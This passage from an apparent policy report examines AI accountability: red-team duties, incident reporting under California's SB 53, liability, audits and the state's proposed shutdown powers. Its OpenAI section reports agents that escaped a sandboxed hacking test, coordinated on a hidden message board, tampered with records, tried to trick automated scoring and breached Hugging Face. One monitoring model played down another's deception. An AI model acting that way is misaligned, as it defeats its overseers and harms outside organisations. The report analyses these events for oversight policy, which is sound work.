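Retesting also requires a definition of "fixed". Many weaknesses in AI systems have no known permanent repair, so Sinha and colleagues recommend several layers of defence that make attacks harder. The rules of engagement could count a weakness as fixed when fewer than, say, 1 in 10,000 attack attempts of a stated kind succeed. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a successful attack. Software can run that many quickly if the host allows it.

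### What a red-teamer can answer for

A red-teamer should answer for the quality and honesty of its work. It is careless if it says it tested for help with chemical weapons but only reran 20 old prompts, and dishonest if it leaves a dangerous answer out of its report to please the client. It also fails if it exaggerates a flaw to win attention, because the developer may then ignore the next warning.

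Red-teamers can miss a flaw without being careless. To judge whether they were careless, a reviewer would need to know which attacks the team tried, how long it had, what access it got and what the client removed from the report. Red-teamers should keep those records as part of their job.

By Porter and colleagues' criterion, red-teamers cannot answer for the decision to release a model unless they have some power over it. Blaming testers for releases would also distort their findings, because they would be safest calling every flaw critical. In the Chinese cases, the managers who told testers to stop or be lenient should answer for what followed.

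But many testers have some power short of a veto. If a tester's contract lets it publish, or its licence requires it to alert a regulator, it should have to explain why it kept quiet about a serious danger. A tester that signed away the right to speak is less responsible for staying silent, though it could have refused the contract.

### Five days before launch

Suppose an outside team discovers the misspelling trick five days before the chatbot's launch. The team calls the flaw critical because the chatbot corrects the user's mistakes as well as listing steps. The developer calls it moderate, saying that the steps are in published textbooks, that the trick works once in 50 attempts, and that the company would suspend anyone who tried that often. Both sides are sincere, and neither is obviously wrong. A proper repair and retest would take three weeks.

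| Who should have the main say | Who decides | Who learns of the flaw | What probably happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | An executive, whom the board may overrule | Company staff, the outside team and perhaps the board | The company adds a quick filter and launches on time |
| The state | A regulator, with advice from government chemists | Officials as well as the company | Under a licensing law, the launch waits. Under a law that only lets officials intervene, it goes ahead unless they act in time |
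| Independent evaluators | The evaluator decides what to conclude, and the company decides whether to launch | Customers and insurers, if the evaluator may publish | The company delays to get a clean report, or launches without one |
| The public | The company, which must defend its decision openly | Everyone learns that a serious flaw is in dispute, but not the prompt | Journalists, customers and legislators press for a delay, perhaps too late |

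Letting the developer decide is quick and keeps dangerous details among few people. However, it also means that the company that would lose money from a delay decides whether one is necessary. A board committee provides some protection if it hears directly from the outside team, but much less if it hears only the executive's account.

Government chemists could judge whether the chatbot's help is real, but they might not get the chance. If a licensed verifier took the full 72 hours the July FRONTIER Act allowed for a referral, the Commerce Secretary would have two days to act before the launch. If the verifier accepted the developer's view of the flaw, it wouldn't refer the flaw at all. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, officials would not have to hurry, but a false alarm could delay the developer by three weeks.

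The evaluator's opinion matters only if someone relies on it. Under California's new law on auditors, the report would go only to the company, so customers might never know that the evaluator and the company had disagreed. The public could do little to resolve the technical question, and five days is too short to convene a panel. But if the company had to announce the disagreement, it would find it harder to dismiss the testers without giving reasons.

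While the developer and the testers dispute how serious a flaw is, the possible harm should determine whether the launch waits. If the dispute is over a possible chemical weapon, the launch should wait, because even a slight chance of mass deaths is far worse than losing three weeks of sales. If it is over rude answers, the launch could reasonably go ahead. The rules of engagement could list the kinds of flaw that delay a launch and name a third expert to settle disputes about severity. The developer and the testers are more likely to agree on these terms before the test, when neither knows the results.

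### Lost warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well the company's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and believed it had isolated them from the internet. Its technical report on the incident shows that staff had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
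- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it with new restrictions.
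- On 7 July, hacking tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

The June alert worked, and responders correctly identified its source. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate that the message board existed or how important it was. People who could recommend stopping the test had received the warning, and they recommended continuing. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

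Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It told law enforcement and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data.

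OpenAI found out only after another alert, on 19 July, about agents attacking its own systems. The next day its investigators matched stolen credentials with Hugging Face's records. OpenAI then told Hugging Face, stopped the tests and, on 21 July, told the public. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off.

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end an experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody responds. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change, since an alarm two weeks before the breach had not been enough to prevent it.

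### What METR could investigate

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their raw written reasoning.

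They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. News reports had described the agents as stealing the test's answers, but the agents could already produce those, so hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

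The inquiry was severely limited. It did not cover the warnings in May and June, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why OpenAI had let the test continue. Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out further problems with the *Brief independent investigation*. The investigators could not question the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the records, although agents running on GPT-5.6 had taken part in the attack. In one case, GPT-5.6 played down another agent's deception.

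OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when the two days it had planned proved too short. It also admitted in its own report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But the public has only the company's word on who knew what before the attack, which is the most important question for accountability.

METR had already called for companies to log such incidents, and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One LessWrong reader called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The comparison fits because an airline cannot choose which week of events the board examines.

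### California's duty to report incidents

California is one of the few places where a developer must tell the government about some AI failures. Under SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers four kinds of incident:

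- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

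The attack on Hugging Face apparently fitted none of them. A state emergency official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

Deception is the category most open to dispute. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's exclusion is narrower. It covers only deception, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls and tamper with records of their actions, and the law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe. But METR found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to hide from people, as opposed to the automated scorer. The state's reading is defensible, but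 another official could have read the law differently.

Even if the law had covered the attack, a report might have come too late. If the alert of 27 June had counted as the discovery, OpenAI would have had until 12 July to report, and by then the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 would not have let the officials who received the report order OpenAI to stop. If a large developer fails to report, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but that penalty does not punish the incident itself.

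SB 53 also does little to inform the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share them with legislators and other agencies. From January 2027, the state must publish an anonymised summary each year. This secrecy protects trade secrets and details that attackers could use. But a company with a weakness that another has already reported could wait months for a warning, and the summary might be too vague to help.

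OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. California's Attorney General announced an investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local. The state is also considering wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

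A wider duty should include near misses. The most useful report from OpenAI would have described the agents' behaviour in late June, before they reached Hugging Face. Companies would need a clear definition of a near miss to avoid sending officials too many reports of trivial faults. One option is to require a report within days, rather than weeks, whenever a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it, even if it harms no one.

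## Who should pay for harm, and what an audit should count for in court

SB 53 does not compensate the victims of an incident, so they have to rely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. A court is also one of the stronger forums in Bovens's sense, because it can make a company hand over documents, question its executives under oath and order it to pay.

Liability can also prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. The developer chooses its own precautions, so officials don't have to work out in advance which test would catch a flaw in next year's model.

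Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A safe harbour protects a defendant from some or all liability if it has taken a specified step, such as passing an audit.

### What a developer would spend on precautions

Suppose a new model might cause an accident that costs other people $2 billion. The developer can release it at once, spend $4 million on extra tests, or spend $9 million on the tests and a slower release. The last two columns show the cost of the precaution plus the damages the developer would pay on average under strict liability.

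| Precaution | Chance of the accident | Total for a company that can pay $2 billion | Total for a company with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $20 million | $5 million |
| Extra tests | 0.4% | $12 million | $6 million |
| Extra tests and a slower release | 0.2% | $13 million | $10 million |

If nobody could sue, either company would save money by doing nothing. With liability, the richer company runs the tests, because they cost $4 million and cut its expected damages by $12 million. It doesn't also slow the release, because that would cost another $5 million and save only $4 million.

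The poorer company can't lose more than it has, so the tests save it only $3 million in expected damages. It skips them, even though they would spare other people $12 million of expected harm. The tests would pay for themselves only if the company had at least about $667 million to lose. A rich company would make the same choice if it expected to pay for only a quarter of the harm, perhaps because victims could seldom prove which model had helped a criminal.

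A negligence rule can lead companies to take the same precautions. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. By that test, a company that skipped the extra tests would be negligent, and one that ran them but released quickly would not, so its victims would get nothing. A court would also have to estimate the probabilities, and for frontier models an expert's guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need that estimate, though victims must still prove that the model caused their loss.

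### Misuse, and agents with no driver

Developers often object that they can't control what people do with their models. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable*, the software executive Amit Shah compared developers to car makers, who aren't held accountable for every reckless driver. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank replied that car makers still have to meet safety standards.

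Both points apply to the chatbot that answers misspelt requests about nerve agents. The attacker is the main culprit, but a court could reasonably ask whether the developer had tested for such an obvious trick. Negligence law is well suited to cases like this. The comparison works much less well for an agent that attacks a stranger's computers on its own, because there is no one in the driver's position to blame.

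The draft SAFE AI Act covers such agents. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If the final text makes that liability strict, a company in Hugging Face's position would not have to show how OpenAI should have isolated its test. That seems fair, since Hugging Face could guard its own servers but not supervise OpenAI's experiment.

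Deciding which actions count as unintended will be the hard part. If a user tells an agent to make money and it commits fraud, the developer will probably blame the instruction and the user will blame the model. A 2025 California bill would at least stop either of them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025).

### California's suit against OpenAI

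On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He relied on two broad laws that long predate frontier AI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explained both claims.

Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. His second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is not a count of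 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and pay $2,500 per violation. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

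OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

A lab can't easily excuse a problem by showing that its rivals share it. In a 1932 case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm, Hand ruled that the tugs should have carried radios for weather warnings, even though most of the industry did without them. California's claims don't depend on negligence, but the same reasoning applies. OpenAI's complaint works better as an argument for general rules than as a defense, because a court order would bind only OpenAI and leave its rivals free to test as before.

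The size of the penalty will depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted every Californian who had read a misleading safety promise, a million readers would bring the total to $2.5 billion for each company. Either way, the penalties would go to public funds, and Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own suit to recover its losses.

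The case shows the strength and weaknesses of liability. A state official had said that the attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, yet Bonta could still sue under general law. But he sued four months after the attack, and OpenAI could not have known beforehand exactly which precautions a judge would consider sufficient.

### What claimants can recover from a failed company

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to invented characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become attached to one of its chatbots and that the company had failed to notify her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families brought similar suits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), the two companies agreed in January 2026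 to settle several of the suits, so no trial established whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reported that the settlements with five families were neither final nor paid. A bankruptcy can pause lawsuits against the company while a court deals with everyone's claims. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are usually paid first. Injured people then share what is left with other ordinary creditors, so a family with a valid claim for $4 million may receive only a fraction of it.

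Character.ai's creditors may not have much to share. The company estimated its debts at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. It plans to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and license its technology to Disney for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Even if creditors received all $44.7 million, it would cover only 45% to 89% of the estimated debts, though the company may have other assets.

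Much of the company's value lay in its staff, whom creditors can't seize. Disney had hired 66 of the 86 employees and expects to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is nine times the price of the licence. A failed manufacturer usually still has a factory to sell, but an AI company's most valuable people can leave before the claimants are paid. Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy* reported that Disney had insisted on doing the deal through the bankruptcy court, citing the start-up's legal risks and shrinking cash.

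The sales are not final. The judge let the sale process go ahead but did not approve the liability releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated. A hearing on the sales was due on 7 December. Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, reported that attorneys general who oppose the sales had asked to delay it by a week.

Lawsuits were only part of what ruined Character.AI, which was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed the cost of computing power and staff as well as legal expenses. But the families' position is what one would expect from the table for victims of a company with few assets. Their best remaining hope of compensation may be Google, because Character.AI's bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against other defendants. Google licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, but says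 it never had a role in designing or managing the start-up's model.

The largest frontier developers could pay claims that would bankrupt Character.AI many times over, but they could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability is therefore least effective at preventing the disasters that most worry safety researchers.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

The first version of California's SB 813 would have let developers obtain protection from most of these claims. The legislature weakened that protection in stages.

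| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit | What an injured person would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certified model gave the defendant a complete defence | Intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care | The usual case, plus evidence to overcome the presumption |
| June 2026 | No special effect in court | The usual case |
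| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | The usual case, with the audit as evidence |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) illustrated the bill's first version with an example. A company buys certified driving software for its taxi-like fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under that version, the pedestrian's family could not have held either the company or the software's developer liable for negligence. The committee secured the change to a presumption that protected only developers.

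Supporters argued that protection would give companies a reason to submit to outside checks that no law required. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the original bill for rewarding cooperation and early action instead of relying on litigation. The numbers in the first table show that this can work. Suppose a strict auditor charges $500,000, requires the $4 million of extra tests, and issues a certificate that blocks all claims. The company with $500 million would pay $4.5 million in total, less than the $5 million it should expect to lose by doing nothing, so it would run tests that it would have skipped under liability alone.

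But a lenient auditor could sell the same certificate without requiring the tests. Both companies would then pay $500,000 and skip the tests. The chance of an accident at the richer company would rise from 0.4% to 1%, and its victims would get nothing instead of full compensation. The Judiciary Committee expected certifiers to compete in this way. It also warned that companies using certified software would avoid looking for dangers, so that nobody could show they had known about them.

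The case for a complete shield therefore depends on auditors being strict, and after the failures of Enron's auditor and the credit-rating agencies, there is little reason to expect that. Even with strict auditors, some accidents would still happen, and a shield would leave the victims to bear their own losses. A better reward for a company that audits well would be protection from punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. The company would still have to compensate the people it harmed.

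### What "relevant" might mean

The enacted clause may change little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out in 2025 that courts can already consider whether a defendant followed good industry standards. According to the legal summary on Mondaq, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but a court might count an audit in the company's favour.

An audit could also count against the company. The text on GovBuddy refers to the fact that an audit "has been performed", whatever the auditor found. If the auditor of the nerve-agent chatbot reported the misspelling trick and the developer did nothing, the report could be a victim's best evidence. Companies would then have good reason to fix what auditors find, but also to order narrow audits that find little.

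*SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from the Business Software Alliance to the bill's author, objects that the clause applies only to audits that follow a standard "identified" under the law, yet the law doesn't say how to identify one. The trade group also warned that companies might feel compelled to buy supposedly voluntary audits in case someone sued them. It wanted the bill to say that the lack of an audit could not by itself prove negligence.

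The first objection is sound, and the state could address it by publishing a list of standards. The second describes an effect that many supporters of audits would welcome. The clause's main advantage is that it lets a judge give a lot of weight to a six-month audit with full access and almost none to four days of testing. But developers can't know beforehand how much an audit will protect them, so the clause gives them only a weak incentive to get one.

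### Whether auditors should pay for a bad audit

If a court may rely on an audit, someone should be held responsible if that audit was careless. AB 1405 lets the state remove an auditor from its registry and refer a violation to the Attorney General, but it does not guarantee victims any compensation. Even some industry groups want more than this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups said auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence.

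Full liability would probably leave nobody willing to do audits. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 and has a 0.1% chance of carelessly missing a flaw that leads to the $2 billion accident. Its expected damages would be $2 million, four times its fee. A cap of 20 times the fee would reduce them to $10,000, but a $10 million claim would still frighten most evaluators. The cap should not protect an auditor who lies or knowingly hides a flaw.

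Victims would also need a clear right to sue auditors. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in new shoes that the magazine had given its seal of approval. She said she had bought them because of the seal. People harmed by an AI agent will usually not have heard of the audit, so a statute would have to say that auditors owe a duty of care to the people a model may injure, as well as to the client.

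### What insurers can and cannot do

Insurance partly solves the problem of companies that can't pay, because the insurer generally still owes the money if its customer goes bankrupt. It can also restore the incentive to be careful. If the law required the company with $500 million to carry $2 billion of cover, an insurer would need to charge about $20 million a year for the risk without the extra tests and $8 million with them, before its own costs. The $12 million saving would easily pay for the tests.

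This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company ran the tests and how much they helped. Otherwise, it will charge the same premium with or without the tests, and the company will skip them. The insurer would therefore need its own experts or a trustworthy auditor. It would be well placed to choose the auditor because, unlike a developer, it loses money if the auditor is too lenient.

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are almost none for catastrophic AI accidents. If six developers each had a 0.4% chance of such an accident every year, one would happen about every 42 years, which is too long to wait to learn whether the premium was right. A fault in one popular model could also produce claims from thousands of businesses in the same week, whereas car crashes are mostly independent of each other. Insurers respond to such risks by limiting what they will pay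 or refusing to cover them. California also forbids insurers to cover losses that a customer caused wilfully.

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them contribute to a common pool up to a legal limit. A pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its rivals' safety, which the White House Accord does not. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would carry a large share of the others' risks, and victims would have to ask Congress for help with losses above the limit.

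## Proposals to divide the responsibility

Developers know their models best, governments can compel developers to act, outside evaluators have less to gain from a model's launch, and the public sees harms that the others miss. Most recent proposals therefore divide the six tasks among several parties. The main objection is that this lets each party blame another when something goes wrong.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person had contributed, and whether that person had acted out of ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the matter, and blaming the whole group, which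 in practice means nobody is held responsible.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. No single person's mistake explains the injuries, because the software had errors, the machine lacked hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and the manufacturer was slow to accept that its product was at fault.

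When everyone involved works for one company, an outsider can get round the problem by holding the whole company to account. That doesn't work when several organisations are involved. Suppose the chatbot that answers misspelt nerve-agent requests passes an audit, and an attacker then uses the flaw. Each organisation might have a true defence. The developer can say that a licensed auditor passed the model. The auditor can say it ran every test in the state's standard, which didn't mention misspellings. The state can say it relied on the auditor.

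### A duty that the developer keeps

The law can already deal with this through the non-delegable duty. A party with such a duty can hire others to do the work but is still liable if they do it badly. In English law, for instance, an employer who pays a specialist to make a workplace safe remains liable to a worker who is injured there because the specialist was careless.

Keeping its own models under control, including by stopping them, is the natural candidate for a duty that an AI developer cannot hand over. The developer is present at every stage of a model's life and can switch it off faster than anyone else. Auditors, regulators and the public could take over parts of the other tasks, but the developer would keep this duty. A clean audit would be evidence that the developer had been careful, but the developer would still have to answer for what the model did. The first version of California's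 SB 813 would have let developers hand the duty over by giving those with certified models a complete defence against negligence claims.

Nissenbaum's remedy was similar. She wanted clearer standards of care for software, and strict liability for the producers of consumer software to give them a strong incentive to prevent errors. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to work out which programmer made the mistake.

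Dividing the tasks is also different from having several parties do the same task. Suppose one careful checker misses 10% of serious flaws. Three equally careful checkers whose mistakes were unrelated would all miss the same flaw 0.1% of the time. But if each is less careful because the other two are also checking, and so misses half the flaws, all three will miss the same one 12.5% of the time, which is worse than one careful checker working alone.

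The numbers are invented, but something similar may have happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Several people handled the alert of 27 June, and apparently none of them had a clear duty to stop the test. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after a severe alert assigns that duty to someone.

### California's plan

The most detailed proposal to divide the tasks is California's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November 2026 and called it "a template" for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services,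 although the report is often described as the work of an expert panel. One of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield, had earlier proposed licensed private regulators. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them.

The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, whereas under SB 53 each large developer writes its own safety framework. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously, from training to deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the IVOs would also give state regulators their unredacted findings. This would fix one problem with METR's November study of Anthropic, which required readers to trust METR's account of the redacted material.

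The plan also puts the burden of proof on the company. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that if a company couldn't show it was complying, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did. This largely answers the many-hands objection, because a developer could no longer defend itself by saying that the auditor had found nothing wrong.

The plan is least clear about who chooses the auditors. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical skill, and the report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, according to CalMatters. Rif Saurous of METR gave the reason at a state Senate hearing in October, saying that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection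 of favourable reactions, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the report excellent and noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays auditors.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on the answers. If the legislature leaves both choices to the developers, California's licensing scheme will be much like the one that failed to keep credit-rating agencies honest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle both accreditation and funding, and the legislature could borrow that idea.

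One recommendation is that California add a surcharge to auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service. This assumes that developers will keep paying for audits. The surcharge would raise little at the audit prices Brundage and colleagues estimated. A 20% surcharge on a $1 million audit of each of six developers comes to $1.2 million, which buys very little computing by the industry's standards.

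### Who may switch a model off

The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes a plan under which the developer has the first duty to contain a fault, and the state steps in only if the developer can't or won't. This is very close to a non-delegable duty with the state as a backstop. A company that ignored an imminent danger would fail in its duty, as would officials who knew about the danger and did nothing. An investigator could use the dates in the records to distinguish the two failures.

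Newsom's order in September had asked about a "kill switch", but the report describes something more complicated, as Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) pointed out. Each developer and the cloud companies that host its models would prepare procedures for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. An IVO would check that they work. According to Wiblin, developers would also have to red-team the ways a shutdown could fail. The model might resist or copy its weights to another machine, or an outsider might get hold of the shutdown controls.

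Officials could order a shutdown only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

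These limits protect against abuse better than anything that applied in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The later investigation would be more convincing if a body that had no part in the order conducted it, since officials seldom conclude that an emergency they acted on was not real.

The power is also limited by how hard it is to disable models that already run on independent outside servers, a difficulty the document acknowledges, according to Al Bayan. The state could act on those models only before their release, through its standards.

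Under another recommendation, developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI research done by AI, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Wiblin, who cares about this part most, warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't get round the cap by relabelling the work. Because the cap would limit a share rather than an amount, a developer held to 20% could also triple its automated research in a year by tripling its total computing power. To prevent this, the state would need to lower the percentage as companies grew, or set the limit in absolute terms.

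### Forty-eight hours

The plan would cut SB 53's deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours but keep the 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. It would also make developers report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt.

The Hugging Face case shows the difference. If the alert of 27 June had counted as the discovery of an incident, OpenAI's report would have been due on 29 June, 12 days before the break-in began, rather than after it. Officials could then have asked why the test was still running. It is less clear whether they could have ordered OpenAI to stop it, because agents' use of an improvised message board may not be compelling evidence of a catastrophe.

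The shorter deadline starts only when someone recognises an incident, so it never starts if a company classes the alert as routine. The definition of "loss of control" will therefore probably matter more than the number of hours. Any sensible definition should include agents reaching the internet when they are supposed to be cut off from it, which OpenAI staff had seen happen in late May.

The plan would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would improve on SB 53, which protects only employees with certain safety duties. Many testers are contractors, and someone a company has just dismissed may have the most to report. But unless the legislature also expands the list of people whistleblowers may report to, those who go to METR could still be unprotected.

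### What the plan leaves out

The report deals only with catastrophic risk. CalMatters points out that it doesn't explore discrimination by automated systems, job losses or threats to children's safety and mental health. It would not help the families who sued Character.AI. Its coauthors argue that once the state has credentialed auditors to test for catastrophic risks, evaluating models for other harms will become easier. That is plausible for licensing and access, but less so for expertise, since a team that can assess a recipe for a nerve agent may know nothing about harm to lonely teenagers.

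None of the recommendations CalMatters lists would compensate anyone or give the public a part in the testing. The unredacted findings would go to the state. The transparency standards might eventually require developers to publish some of those findings, but the legislature would have to decide that too.

### Reactions, and the calendar

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation. That statement commits Anthropic to very little, and developers' lawyers will care more about the wording of the bill. Trade associations are likely to be less supportive. Several opposed an earlier version of SB 813, according to the California State Assembly, even though that bill only created a voluntary scheme.

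If companies sue, Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, expects them to argue that the law violates their freedom of speech, that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, or that the shutdown power denies them due process. The due process claim would be weaker if the law guaranteed a hearing within days. The claim about California's borders is harder to prevent through careful drafting, because a model that Californians use may have been trained anywhere.

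Most of the other criticism comes from people who want the plan to go faster. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or act under his existing powers. It also welcomed a recommendation to count a company as a large frontier developer if it spends enough on research, whatever its revenue. The rules would then also cover laboratories that have few customers but can still train a dangerous model.

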